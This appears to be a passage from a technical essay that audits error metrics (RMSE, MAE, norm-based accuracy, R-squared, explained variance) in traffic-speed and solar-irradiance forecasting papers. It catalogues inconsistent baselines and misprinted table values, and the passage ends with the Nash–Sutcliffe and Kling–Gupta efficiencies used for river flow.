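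| Model | Shenzhen, 2018 | Shenzhen, 2020 | Los Angeles, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 24.8 | 14.4 | 58.7 |
| ARIMA | 14.4 | 13.1 | 58.2 |
| Support vector regression | 24.8 | 14.4 | 58.7 |
| GCN | 26.0 | 14.5 | 58.7 |
| GRU | 14.3 | 14.5 | 58.6 |
| T-GCN (2018) or A3T-GCN (2020) | 14.5 | 14.5 | 58.7 |

The Los Angeles rows agree to within 1 percent. The 2018 Shenzhen rows fall into two groups, one near 25 and one near 14.4, so they cannot all come from the same test set on the same scale.

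This undermines the preprint's most impressive figures. Zhao and colleagues report that T-GCN's 15-minute RMSE in Shenzhen is 50.6 percent below the historical average's and 57.8 percent below GCN's. If T-GCN had halved the historical average's RMSE on the same speeds, it would also have halved the gap between accuracy and 1, raising accuracy from 0.68 to 0.84, but the table lists 0.73.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the Shenzhen baselines without comment. The RMSE of the historical average fell from 7.92 to 4.30, and GCN's fell from 9.27 to 5.66. T-GCN's RMSE of 3.92 is only about 9 percent lower than the new figure for the historical average and 31 percent lower than the new one for GCN. A change of units can't explain the revision, because accuracy and R-squared don't depend on units and they changed too. The historical average's accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.70, and its R-squared rose from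 0.79 to 0.83.

R-squared allows a similar check. RMSE divided by the square root of one minus R-squared is the standard deviation of the observations, so it should be the same for every model. In Los Angeles it is 13.8 or 13.9 for every model at 15 minutes except ARIMA. The revised Shenzhen rows still disagree, with 10.4 for the historical average, 9.8 for GRU and 10.1 for A3T-GCN. As a result, support vector regression has a higher R-squared than GRU (0.842 against 0.833) despite a higher RMSE (4.15 against 4.00), which is impossible when both scores come from the same pooled data. T-GCN likewise has a higher R-squared than A3T-GCN at 15 minutes despite a higher RMSE.

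ARIMA is a special case because its scores are averages over the roads. Its R-squared in Los Angeles is so low that the preprint shows an asterisk instead of a number, although an RMSE of 10.0 and a standard deviation of 13.9 would give an R-squared of about 0.48 on pooled data. The likely reason for the difference is that pooled scoring gives credit for capturing speed differences between roads, while road-by-road scoring does not.

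Leaving ARIMA aside, the preprint reports three explained variances that are lower than the corresponding R-squared, which is impossible. For GRU at 45 minutes in Shenzhen, the difference is only 0.0001. At 60 minutes in Shenzhen, GRU has an R-squared of 0.8442 and an explained variance of 0.8321. At 60 minutes in Los Angeles, support vector regression has an R-squared of 0.6336 and an explained variance of 0.5593. The next cell, for GCN, also contains 0.5593, so the value was probably copied by mistake. T-GCN's explained variance of 0.8626 at 15 minutes in Shenzhen is possible but suspicious. With an R-squared of 0.8541, it implies that the forecasts were too high or too low by 0.95 on average, while the figures for 30 minutes imply almost no bias.

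### Why similar R-squared values go with accuracies of 0.73 and 0.91

For 15-minute forecasts, T-GCN has nearly the same R-squared in both cities but much higher accuracy in Los Angeles. The two checks above also give the mean speed, because the square of the root mean square speed equals the variance plus the square of the mean.

| T-GCN at 15 minutes | Shenzhen | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 10.3 | 57.1 |
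| Standard deviation | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| R-squared | 0.854 | 0.863 |
| Norm-based accuracy | 0.731 | 0.913 |
| Accuracy of a constant forecast at the mean | 0.29 | 0.76 |

In Los Angeles the mean speed is about four times the standard deviation, while in Shenzhen the two are about equal. Zhao and colleagues mention zero values on Shenzhen roads with no taxis, which would lower the mean and widen the spread. Norm-based accuracy compares the errors with the full size of the speeds, so the same errors give a higher accuracy when the average speed is high. Forecasting the mean for every Los Angeles road at all times gives an accuracy of 0.76, and the historical average gives 0.873.

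Adding a constant $c$ to every forecast and every observation isolates the effect. No error changes, so MAE, RMSE, R-squared and explained variance stay exactly as they were. But accuracy becomes

$$1-\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(y)+(\bar{y}+c)^2}} ,$$

which approaches 1 as $c$ grows. Adding 47 to the Shenzhen speeds gives them about the same mean as those in Los Angeles and raises T-GCN's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.93. Subtracting the mean in each city leaves accuracies of 0.62 and 0.63, as close together as the R-squared values.

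Speed has a natural zero, so nobody would add 47 to it in practice, but a traffic manager might well forecast how far speeds fall below a free-flowing speed of 70. Expressing the Los Angeles forecasts that way leaves their information and errors unchanged but lowers their accuracy from 0.91 to 0.73.

Jiang, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *A Dynamic Temporal Self-attention Graph Convolutional Network for Traffic Prediction*, found a similar gap. Their model's accuracy was 0.91 in Los Angeles and 0.69 in Shenzhen, which they attributed to persistently unstable data in Shenzhen. The R-squared values are 0.87 and 0.82, so Shenzhen may be somewhat harder to forecast, but most of the accuracy gap comes from its lower mean. Subtracting each city's mean from its data would give accuracies of 0.64 and 0.58.

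Accuracy also understates how quickly forecasts worsen as the horizon lengthens. Zhao and colleagues conclude that T-GCN is insensitive to the forecast horizon. This is fair for Shenzhen, where RMSE rises by 2.5 percent between 15 and 60 minutes. In Los Angeles, RMSE rises by 42 percent over the same range, while accuracy falls only from 0.913 to 0.876.

R-squared also has a weakness here, because its reference forecast is one constant for all roads. Even the historical average has an R-squared of 0.71 in Los Angeles and, in the revised table, 0.83 in Shenzhen. If the historical average is used as the reference forecast instead, T-GCN's skill score for mean squared error at 15 minutes is 53 percent in Los Angeles and about 17 percent in Shenzhen. At 60 minutes in Los Angeles it is only 5 percent, although R-squared is still 0.73. These skill scores are a far better measure of what the neural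 network adds than any of the five published scores.

### The reasons given for five scores

Zhao and colleagues write that RMSE and MAE measure error, that accuracy measures "prediction precision", and that R-squared and explained variance "calculate the correlation coefficient". The last claim is wrong, and Zhu and colleagues repeat it.

A correlation coefficient ignores both a constant offset and a wrong scale. If every forecast is exactly twice the observed speed, the correlation is a perfect 1, but explained variance is 0 and R-squared is negative. *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk* (2026), a paper on gene activity, gives the correct relationship: the squared correlation is the R-squared that the forecasts would have after the best possible shift and rescaling. Explained variance allows only the shift. Therefore

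$$R^2 \le \text{explained variance} \le \text{correlation}^2 .$$

The differences can be large. In the gene study, one set of predictions has a median R-squared of −0.012 and a median squared correlation of 0.232.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a fuller justification in *Spatial-Temporal Tensor Graph Convolutional Network for Traffic Prediction*. They include MAE because RMSE amplifies large gaps between forecast and observation. (They attribute this to the square root, but it comes from the squaring.) They add the other three scores because RMSE and MAE "merely" calculate a distance. But accuracy and R-squared only rescale RMSE, and their own model's R-squared equals its explained variance at every horizon in Shenzhen.

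Other papers rely on custom. *AST-GIN* (2022) applies the five scores to forecasts of charging-station availability for electric vehicles and calls them "commonly used". A study of hourly sunlight in Korea also used them. Jiang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A Joint Topology-Data Fusion Graph Network for Robust Traffic Speed Prediction*, expect the five to offer insight "across various dimensions". None of these papers ties a score to a decision made with the forecast or discusses whether the model should forecast a mean or a median.

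### Errors that travelled with the table

The impossible 0.5593 reappears in the 2020 and 2021 tables. Xu and colleagues also made new mistakes when copying the older results. Their table gives GRU an R-squared of 4.0915 at 30 minutes in Los Angeles, though R-squared cannot exceed 1. That number is GRU's MAE at 45 minutes. The 45-minute MAE cell contains the 60-minute MAE, and the 60-minute MAE cell contains the missing R-squared, 0.7957, so GRU's 60-minute MAE appears far lower than any other model's.

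Some slips are noticeable only when a reader divides RMSE by one minus accuracy, which gives the root mean square speed. Xu and colleagues print T-GCN's accuracy at 45 minutes in Shenzhen as 0.7552 instead of 0.7252. With an RMSE of 3.9950, the printed value implies a root mean square speed of 16.3, while the neighbouring horizons imply 14.5. The slips don't affect the paper's main result, which has stronger evidence behind it than T-GCN had. Once two misprinted Los Angeles MAEs are corrected, the new model has the lowest MAE and RMSE at every horizon in both cities. The misprints are GRU's 0.7957 and ARIMA's 0.6891, which was 7.6891 in the earlier papers.

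The 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues misprints the formula for R-squared. It multiplies each squared error by the squared deviation of the observation from the mean, instead of dividing the sum of one by the sum of the other. For their Los Angeles data, that formula would typically produce values in the negative thousands, so the printed 0.9095 must come from a different calculation. The same lead author's 2023 paper has the formula right. (*Tree Models Machine Learning to Identify Liquid Metal based Alloy Superconductor* (2025) prints the fraction upside down, and uses "accuracy" for the share of predictions within 5 kelvin of the true value.)

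The results in the 2025 traffic paper also contain errors. Three Los Angeles models have a higher R-squared than explained variance. One of them, A3T-GCN, has an R-squared of 0.9077, identical to its accuracy, but its RMSE implies an R-squared near 0.88. The paper also tests its models on highway speeds from Seattle, where the historical average has exactly the same RMSE as in Los Angeles, 7.3067. Most Seattle rows imply a root mean square speed of about 57.7, which gives an RMSE of 6.80 at the historical average's accuracy of 0.8821. The table lists 6.8031 as the historical average's MAE, so the RMSE was probably entered one row too low.

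Zhao and colleagues used the asterisk for values too small to matter, but Jiang and colleagues in 2025 used it for values below zero. The difference matters for R-squared because only a negative value means that a forecast is worse than a constant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Enhances In-Context Learning for LLM-Based Mobile Traffic Prediction* (2026) correctly gives the range of R-squared as minus infinity to 1.

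### Claims of progress

Zhu and colleagues also claim that A3T-GCN has the best result on all metrics, but it has the lowest MAE in only two of the eight comparisons, the 45- and 60-minute forecasts for Shenzhen. GRU has a lower MAE than A3T-GCN in five of the eight.

The 2023 model of Jiang and colleagues shows how much a model's ranking depends on the choice of baselines. They compared it with A3T-GCN, T-GCN, ARIMA and two other neural networks, and reported that it had the lowest RMSE in Shenzhen, 4.40. They left out the historical average, whose scores in the 2020 table are better than the new model's on all five metrics, including an RMSE of 4.30 and an MAE of 2.78 against 2.92. Both sets of scores imply a root mean square speed of 14.36, which suggests that they come from the same test data. Readers could not have learned this from the five scores in the 2023 table, because it did not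 include the historical average.

Researchers still use these data sets. *Beyond Attention* (2025) tests a new model on both the Shenzhen and the Los Angeles speeds. But several recent traffic papers report a different set of scores. *Efficient Traffic Prediction at Scale* (2026) and *Structure-Guided Spatiotemporal Attention Graph Neural Network for Traffic Flow Prediction* (2026) both use MAE, RMSE and MAPE, and the second still includes T-GCN as a baseline. *FedLLM* (2026) adds R-squared to those three, for a "balanced evaluation of both accuracy and robustness".

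Dropping norm-based accuracy, R-squared and explained variance removes most of the duplication and makes disagreements easier to see. In *Structure-Guided Spatiotemporal Attention Graph Neural Network for Traffic Flow Prediction*, the ranking of two baselines at 15 minutes on PeMS03, a set of traffic counts, depends on the score. ASTGCN has the lower MAE (14.40 against 14.87) and MAPE (12.26 against 13.37 percent), while GMAN has the lower RMSE (23.15 against 25.17). With the five older scores, GMAN would have led on RMSE, accuracy and R-squared, and ASTGCN's lower MAE could have looked like an exception.

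## Hourly irradiance at 42 Korean stations

In *Day-Ahead Hourly Solar Irradiance Forecasting*, Jeon, Choi and Lee (2022) applied the T-GCN design and Zhao and colleagues' five scores to solar forecasting, with 42 Korean weather stations in place of roads. Their model, MST-GCN, uses temperature, humidity, cloud cover and other variables from each station and its nearest neighbours. The main baselines (GCN, GRU and T-GCN) use only past irradiance. Jeon and colleagues trained the models on hourly data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020. They filled in zeros where irradiance values were missing between sunset and sunrise.

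A full test year is a strength. *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (2021), a review of 180 papers on solar power, found some evidence that researchers pick favourable test days and recommended testing on at least one year of data.

In the main comparison, MST-GCN has the best score on every metric, with an RMSE of 0.23, an MAE of 0.12, an accuracy of 0.79, and 0.94 for both R-squared and explained variance.

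### One hour ahead, with two neighbours

The title describes the forecasts as day-ahead, but the headline scores are for one hour ahead. The study's other tables give more complete results. RMSE and MAE are in megajoules per square metre per hour (MJ/m²).

| Model | History | Forecast | RMSE | MAE | Accuracy | R-squared | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST-GCN, 2 neighbours (headline) | 12 h | next hour | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
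| MST-GCN, 4 neighbours | 12 h | next hour | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Support vector regression | 12 h | next hour | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GRU | 12 h | next hour | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GRU | 24 h | next hour | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MST-GCN, 4 neighbours | 24 h | next 24 hours | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| T-GCN | 24 h | next 24 hours | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

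The caption of the main comparison gives the number of neighbouring stations as four. But when Jeon and colleagues tested one to nine neighbours, they got the headline scores with two. With four, the RMSE is 0.27, the same as for support vector regression, which here fits a linear function to the last 12 hours of irradiance.

The RMSE also varies erratically with the number of neighbours. From one neighbour to six, it is 0.28, 0.23, 0.26, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.24, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of geography. Jeon and colleagues describe no validation period separate from the test year, so they may have chosen two neighbours because two happened to give the lowest RMSE in 2020.

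A plain GRU with 24 hours of history matches all five headline scores without using neighbouring stations or weather variables. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that GRU matches or outperforms their model at one and three hours when both are given that much history. MST-GCN's advantage is at longer horizons. Its RMSE over the next 24 hours is 23 percent below that of T-GCN, the best baseline. The longer-horizon scores are less flattering than the headline scores, but are therefore better evidence for the model.

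Some of the baselines are weaker than they need to be. Support vector regression has the lowest RMSE of the models that use irradiance alone, but Jeon and colleagues left it out of the longer forecasts. They kept the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network, but its scores there come from a version that also receives the weather variables. Adding those variables raises the MLP's RMSE for the next hour from 0.34 to 0.86, and that of support vector regression from 0.27 to 0.92. A linear function could have given the additional inputs a weight of zero and stayed at 0.27, so the likely cause is a poor fit rather than useless weather data.

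RMSE and MAE also rank support vector regression and GRU differently when both use 12 hours of history. Support vector regression has the lower RMSE and GRU the lower MAE. Jeon and colleagues also mark GRU as better on accuracy and R-squared, although the two models' scores are equal to two decimals. A model cannot have both the higher RMSE and the higher R-squared on one pooled test set, so they may have averaged some scores over stations.

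HyperAI's public leaderboard *Solar Irradiance Forecasting On Automated*, where MST-GCN is the only entry so far, introduces another error by listing the model's RMSE of 0.23 as an MSE. An actual MSE of 0.23 on these data would mean an RMSE of 0.48 and an R-squared of about 0.72. Identical forecasts submitted with the correct MSE of 0.053 would appear to cut the error by more than three quarters.

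### Recovering the scale

Jeon and colleagues say they scaled every variable to a range of 0 to 1, and they judge the MLP's errors as if they were on that scale, where an RMSE of 0.23 would be almost a quarter of the full range. But the historical average has an RMSE of 1.03. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average of past values can't be off by more than 1, so the errors must be in other units.

The study also reports RMSE divided by the mean observation, so dividing RMSE by that ratio recovers the mean. The recovered mean is between 0.56 and 0.61 MJ/m² for every model in the main comparison except support vector regression with the weather variables (0.48). An hourly mean of about 0.6 MJ/m² is equivalent to about 165 W/m² and adds up to 14 MJ/m² over 24 hours, a plausible daily total for Korea. If the mean covered only daylight hours, the daily total would be about half that, so the scores must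 include the night.

In more familiar units, the headline RMSE is therefore 64 W/m² and the MAE is 33 W/m². For forecasts of the next 24 hours, the RMSE is 100 W/m². The 2021 review warns that errors on scaled data are hard to interpret and can mislead. Here the errors are in physical units, but the mention of scaling makes them look much worse than they are.

The divisions used on the traffic tables give a root mean square of about 1.08 MJ/m² and a standard deviation of about 0.90 here. They also show that the accuracy of 0.32 printed for the MLP with irradiance alone is a misprint. With that model's RMSE of 0.34, an accuracy of 0.32 would require a root mean square of 0.50, while a root mean square of 1.08 gives an accuracy of about 0.68. Since 0.32 is 1 minus 0.68, someone probably forgot the last step of the formula, subtracting from 1.

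A constant forecast equal to the mean would have an accuracy of 0.16 or 0.17. ARIMA did no better, with an accuracy of 0.16 and an explained variance of zero. For the Los Angeles speeds, a constant forecast had an accuracy of 0.76. Irradiance has a low mean relative to its variation, so norm-based accuracy is lower than R-squared here, although it gave the Los Angeles models high scores.

### What the sun alone explains

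Part of any irradiance forecast requires no knowledge of the weather. *SolarSeer* (2025), which presents a forecasting system for the United States, treats the difference between actual and clear-sky irradiance as the uncertain component and attributes it mainly to clouds. The rest follows from the position of the sun. R-squared and explained variance measure both components together, so a forecast that is low at dawn, high at noon and zero at night scores better than a constant forecast even if it ignores the weather.

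A simple model shows how large this credit is. Suppose the sun shines for 12 hours a day, and cloudless irradiance rises and falls as half a sine wave. Clouds multiply it by a random factor that doesn't depend on the time of day. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of this factor divided by its mean. A forecaster who knows the time and the average cloudiness, but nothing about today's weather, then has

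$$R^2=\frac{a}{a+c^2}, \qquad a = 1-\frac{4}{\pi^2}\approx 0.595 .$$

Here $a$ is the variation due to the daily cycle and $c^2$ is the variation due to clouds. If $c$ is 0.2, R-squared is 0.94, the same as the headline figure for the Korean stations. If $c$ is 0.4, R-squared is 0.79. Scoring only the daylight hours changes $a$ to $1-8/\pi^2$, or 0.189, and lowers the two R-squared values to 0.83 and 0.54. Explained variance equals R-squared in each case because the forecast has no bias.

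The mean of 0.6 and standard deviation of 0.90 in the Korean tables give a rough estimate of 0.58 for $c$, which here includes seasonal changes as well as clouds. A forecast based only on the time of day would then have an R-squared of about 0.64. Adding each month's average brightness, which can be worked out from the monthly scores, raises it to about 0.74. Real sunlight is somewhat more concentrated around noon than half a sine wave, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

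By this estimate, a forecast based only on the month and hour would explain as much variance as T-GCN, whose R-squared for the next 24 hours is 0.74, and more than GRU (0.71) or GCN (0.65). MST-GCN is clearly better at 0.84, with a squared error more than a third lower than the calendar forecast's would be.

The study has no such baseline. Its historical average has an R-squared of −0.29, apparently because it averages the preceding 12 hours. That average is near zero soon after sunrise and highest just after sunset, whereas irradiance peaks around midday. On identical cloudless days with 12 hours of light, the 12-hour average would have an R-squared of −0.48. The average for the same hour on previous days would have been a much stronger baseline.

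The study's correlation coefficients also conceal the sun's influence. The correlation with irradiance is 0.16 for the hour of the day and 0.00 for the day of the year, since a straight line can't represent a cycle. Yet removing the year and the day of the year from MST-GCN's inputs raised its RMSE from 0.27 to 0.37. (Removing two more variables brought it back to 0.33, so here too some of the change may be noise.)

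### With and without the night

Three studies report scores both for all hours and for daylight alone, and one of them includes the simple forecast missing from the Korean study. In *Horizon-Dependent Solar Irradiance Forecasting with Boosted Trees, and Seasonal Baselines*, Mohamed, Akgun and colleagues (2026) forecast irradiance at Omdurman in Sudan from measurements taken every ten minutes. Their baselines include one that repeats the value from the same time the previous day and ordinary persistence, which repeats the latest value. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, is the best model for forecasts one hour ahead.

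*Efficient Deep Learning for Short-Term Solar Irradiance Time Series Forecasting* compares ten neural networks on satellite data for Ho Chi Minh City, also one hour ahead. In *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) forecast the output of a small solar array in Southampton by combining five models. They scored the forecasts once on randomly chosen days and once in time order, training the models only on earlier data.

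| Forecast | RMSE, all hours | RMSE, daylight | R-squared, all hours | R-squared, daylight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdurman, latest value | 105.5 | 153.6 | 0.872 | 0.607 |
| Omdurman, same time yesterday | 19.8 | 29.5 | 0.9955 | 0.9855 |
| Omdurman, CatBoost | 16.1 | 23.9 | 0.9970 | 0.9905 |
| Ho Chi Minh City, best network | 53.1 | 75.2 | 0.970 | 0.931 |
| Southampton, random days | 139.9 | 206.8 | 0.859 | 0.765 |
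| Southampton, time order | 194.4 | 301.0 | 0.704 | 0.506 |

RMSE is in watts for Southampton, where the array's capacity is about 1,660 watts, and in W/m² elsewhere.

At Omdurman, copying yesterday's values gives an R-squared of 0.9955, higher than any in the Korean study. This is partly because the test covered November and December, when the sky there changed little from day to day. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the high values partly to the daily cycle, and give more weight to daylight errors and to skill relative to copying yesterday's values.

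Such high values also make real improvements hard to see. CatBoost raises R-squared only from 0.9955 to 0.9970, but this means a 19 percent lower RMSE and a 34 percent lower mean squared error. Ordinary persistence is a poor reference because it does not account for the sun's movement. Its R-squared falls from 0.87 at one hour to 0.07 at three hours and −1.42 at six. It recovers completely at 24 hours, because the latest value then comes from the same time of day as the value being forecast.

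In all three studies, excluding the night raises RMSE and lowers R-squared. If the night forecasts are correct, the two R-squared values are related by

$$1-R^2_{\text{all}}=\left(1-R^2_{\text{day}}\right)\frac{V}{V+(1-p)\mu^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of hours with daylight, and $\mu$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of irradiance in those hours. Adding the night dilutes the squared error, because the new errors are all zero. It dilutes the variance less, because it adds the contrast between day and night. The unexplained share therefore always shrinks, and it shrinks most where the days are bright and steady.

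In Southampton, 99 percent of the squared error in the time-ordered test comes from daylight, which makes up only 41 percent of the hours. Leaving out the night multiplies the mean squared error by 2.4 but the variance by only 1.4. The daylight R-squared of 0.506 is also not far above the 0.476 of a simple reference that adjusts yesterday's output for today's irradiance. Dehghan and colleagues found that the corresponding 2.9 percent reduction in RMSE could be due to chance. (The R-squared of 0.765 on random days looks much better, but that test also covers more of the year, so the order of the data is not the only difference.)

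With half the hours dark, the formula lowers the headline R-squared for the Korean data from 0.94 to about 0.89, and the R-squared for the next 24 hours from 0.84 to about 0.72. Norm-based accuracy would stay at 0.79 and 0.66 respectively, and RMSE would rise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

R-squared is close to meaningless for the night alone. In Ho Chi Minh City, the network Mamba has an R-squared of −2.43 at night, against 0.64 for the best model overall. The best model's R-squared and its mean squared error of 0.93 imply that the observations have a standard deviation of only 1.6 W/m², so Mamba's RMSE is about 3 W/m². An error of that size at night makes no difference to anyone running a solar plant, though the study describes it as poor performance.

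Daylight scores depend on which hours count as daylight. Dehghan and colleagues count the hours with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, a rule that doesn't depend on the weather. Mohamed and colleagues count the times when measured irradiance was above 20 W/m². This also excludes very dark moments in the middle of the day, so some of the error from forecasting bright sun just before a heavy storm might not be counted. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022) recommends a limit of 5 to 10 degrees for validation but still recommends forecasting every hour, because the first and last hours of light can matter a great deal for managing energy.

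Forecasting daily totals removes the day-night cycle. For Juliaca, high in the Peruvian Andes, *Predicting global horizontal irradiance using regression-based machine learning models in high-altitude environments* reports a best R-squared of 0.39 for the next day's total. The RMSE is 0.896 kilowatt-hours per square metre, an average of only 37 W/m² over 24 hours. The R-squared is low because daily totals vary little, and little of that variation is as predictable as the day-night cycle.

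### A bias that explained variance ignores

Capturing the daily cycle raises explained variance as much as it raises R-squared, but explained variance also ignores bias. In the Korean study, this reverses the ranking of GCN and GRU when they forecast the next six hours from 12 hours of history. GCN is better on RMSE (0.56 against 0.65), MAE (0.38 against 0.41), accuracy (0.48 against 0.40) and R-squared (0.62 against 0.55), while GRU is better only on explained variance (0.64 against 0.63).

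The difference between GRU's two values implies that its forecasts were on average about 0.27 MJ/m² too high or too low, almost half the mean irradiance. Jeon and colleagues note that GRU usually has the higher explained variance but don't connect this with bias.

Bias also affects the comparison between months. In forecasts for the next 24 hours, GCN's R-squared in April is 0.60, below its monthly average of 0.66, while its explained variance is 0.72, slightly above its average of 0.71. The gap between the two April scores corresponds to a bias of about 0.4 MJ/m², or 46 percent of April's mean. GCN has no calendar information and ignores the order of the hours, so it probably forecasts too little sun in a bright month. MST-GCN's R-squared and explained variance in April are both 0.90, so it has little or no bias.

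### The best month and the worst

RMSE, accuracy and R-squared always rank models in the same order, but they can rank months differently because each month has its own mean and variance. The table shows MST-GCN's scores for forecasts of the next 24 hours in four months of 2020, with the mean irradiance implied by those scores.

| Month | Mean | RMSE | MAE | RMSE / mean | Accuracy | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
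| January | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 79% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| April | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 43% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| July | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 83% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| December | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 59% | 0.69 | 0.87 |

December is the best month by RMSE and MAE, and April is the best by the other three scores. January's scores conflict the most. It has the second-lowest RMSE, after December, but the second-highest error relative to the mean, after July. Errors in MJ/m² are smaller in winter because the weak sun and long nights reduce irradiance. A grid operator who has to replace missing solar energy would therefore still find January easier than April. R-squared measures how much the model improves on a constant forecast for that month.

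MST-GCN and GRU also swap ranks in January, when MST-GCN has a lower RMSE (0.25 against 0.29) but a higher MAE (0.18 against 0.17). These scores imply that the sizes of MST-GCN's errors have a standard deviation of 0.17, against 0.24 for GRU. MST-GCN makes slightly larger errors on average but fewer very large ones, which is reasonable for a model trained on squared error, as it was. T-GCN also has a lower MAE than MST-GCN in January and in October. Its October MAE is 0.22 against 0.23, despite a higher RMSE.

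Jeon and colleagues attribute these reversals to Korea's regular winter weather, which makes repeating patterns more useful. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the patterns help only on MAE. The choice between forecasting the median and the mean is a simpler possible explanation, but testing it would require the individual forecasts.

### Clear and overcast skies

The scores by cloud cover are also for the next 24 hours. MST-GCN has an RMSE of 0.32 under clear skies and 0.37 under completely overcast skies, an increase of 16 percent. As a share of each group's mean irradiance, the RMSE rises much more, from 52 to 72 percent. R-squared falls from 0.88 to 0.81, so the unexplained share of the variance grows by more than half.

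Whether GCN does better under overcast skies than under clear ones depends on the metric. Its RMSE is lowest under overcast skies, at 0.52 compared with 0.53 under clear skies. But its error relative to the mean rises from 87 percent under clear skies to 101 percent under overcast ones, and its R-squared falls from 0.67 to 0.61. RMSE is lower under overcast skies because there is less sunlight to misjudge, so a reader who looked only at RMSE would wrongly conclude that GCN forecasts best there.

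However, comparing these groups does not cleanly test the effect of cloud. The scores imply a mean of 0.62 MJ/m² for clear hours and 0.52 for overcast ones, a surprisingly small difference. Night hours probably make up a larger share of the clear group, or the cloud observations may belong to a different hour from the irradiance. Jeon and colleagues also credit MST-GCN with overcoming a shortage of cloudy examples, but hours with at least eight tenths of cloud make up 41 percent of their data, compared with 32 percent for hours with at most two tenths.

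Comparing MST-GCN with another model on the same hours avoids the problem of different means, but the result depends on which model is chosen. MST-GCN's RMSE is 20 percent lower than T-GCN's under clear skies and 27 percent lower under overcast skies, so its advantage seems to grow with cloud. Compared with GRU, its advantage shrinks from 29 percent under clear skies to 24 percent under overcast skies.

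## River flow and the argument over R-squared

Hydrologists have judged streamflow models for more than fifty years by R-squared, which they call the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) after J. E. Nash and J. V. Sutcliffe, who introduced it in 1970. In *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025) note that hydrologists often take its prominence for granted, and look for both social and technical reasons for it.

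River flow is a hard test for any score. It can't fall below zero, it is low on most days, and in a flood it can rise to many times its average. It often follows a strong yearly cycle, much as irradiance follows a daily one. Hydrologists use the score to build their models as well as to grade them. A typical model calculates each day's flow from rain, temperature and evaporation, using a few adjustable parameters such as how much water the soil holds. Hydrologists calibrate the model by searching for the parameter values that score best on past data, so any quirk of the score affects the calibrated model.

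### The best-scoring spread is too small

Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, split NSE into three parts. Let $r$ be the correlation between forecasts and observations, $a$ the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations, and $b$ the bias divided by the standard deviation of the observations. The variance of the errors is $\sigma_f^2+\sigma_y^2-2r\sigma_f\sigma_y$. Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error. Dividing that by $\sigma_y^2$ and subtracting the result from one gives

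$$\text{NSE} = 2ar-a^2-b^2 = r^2-(a-r)^2-b^2 .$$

The second form shows that, for a given correlation, NSE is highest when $b=0$ and $a=r$, where it equals $r^2$. Real models have correlations below 1, so the best-scoring forecast varies less than the river does. With a correlation of 0.8, a forecast with 80 percent of the observed spread scores 0.64, while forecasts with 60 percent or 100 percent of it both score 0.60.

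How much a bias lowers NSE depends on how variable the river's flow is. Forecasts that are 20 percent too high on average lose 0.16 of NSE to bias on a steady river, where the standard deviation is half the mean. On a flashy river, where the standard deviation is twice the mean, they lose only 0.01, so a model can score well there despite overestimating the total volume of water by a fifth.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on 49 Austrian basins. They calibrated a simple daily model with six adjustable parameters on five years of data and checked it on the next three. When they maximised NSE, the simulated spread was within 10 percent of the observed spread in only 18 percent of the basins, and the bias exceeded 10 percent in 16 percent of them. The simulated spread was still too small in the three later years.

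Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. A perfect forecast of the mean should vary less than the outcome because it leaves out the unpredictable part. If $f$ is the true mean given the available information, the covariance of $f$ and $y$ equals the variance of $f$, so $r=\sigma_f/\sigma_y=a$. The statistician in Gneiting's simulation therefore issues forecasts with exactly the spread that NSE favours. If she stretched them to match the spread of the asset, her high forecasts would on average be too high.

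An engineer who needs a simulated record to design a flood channel has a different problem, because the simulated peaks must be as high as real ones. Gupta and colleagues separate the two uses with two regression lines, which they show for the Pitten River after calibration on NSE. Regressing observed flow on simulated flow gives a slope of 0.96, so a given simulated value is close to right on average. Regressing simulated flow on observed flow gives a slope of only 0.77, so when a flood does come, the model tends to underestimate it. They consider the first line sensible for forecasts in ordinary conditions and the second better for judging whether a model can reproduce floods. (Smooth forecasts of passing cloud raise the same question.)

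### The Kling–Gupta efficiency

As an alternative, Gupta and colleagues gave each part its own ideal value of 1 and measured how far a model is from all three at once:

$$\text{KGE} = 1-\sqrt{(r-1)^2+(a-1)^2+(\beta-1)^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the mean forecast divided by the mean observation. KGE stands for Kling–Gupta efficiency. When they calibrated the Austrian models on KGE, both the spread and the mean came within 10 percent of the observed values in every basin, and the correlations were almost the same as before. In three basins the result looks paradoxical.

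| River | Calibrated on | NSE | Correlation | Spread ratio $a$ | Mean ratio $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaya | NSE | 0.484 | 0.714 | 0.871 | 1.019 |
| Zaya | KGE | 0.452 | 0.733 | 1.026 | 1.001 |
| Pitten | NSE | 0.742 | 0.863 | 0.899 | 1.028 |
| Pitten | KGE | 0.730 | 0.866 | 1.004 | 1.016 |
| Glan | NSE | 0.786 | 0.888 | 0.912 | 1.028 |
| Glan | KGE | 0.776 | 0.889 | 1.002 | 1.007 |

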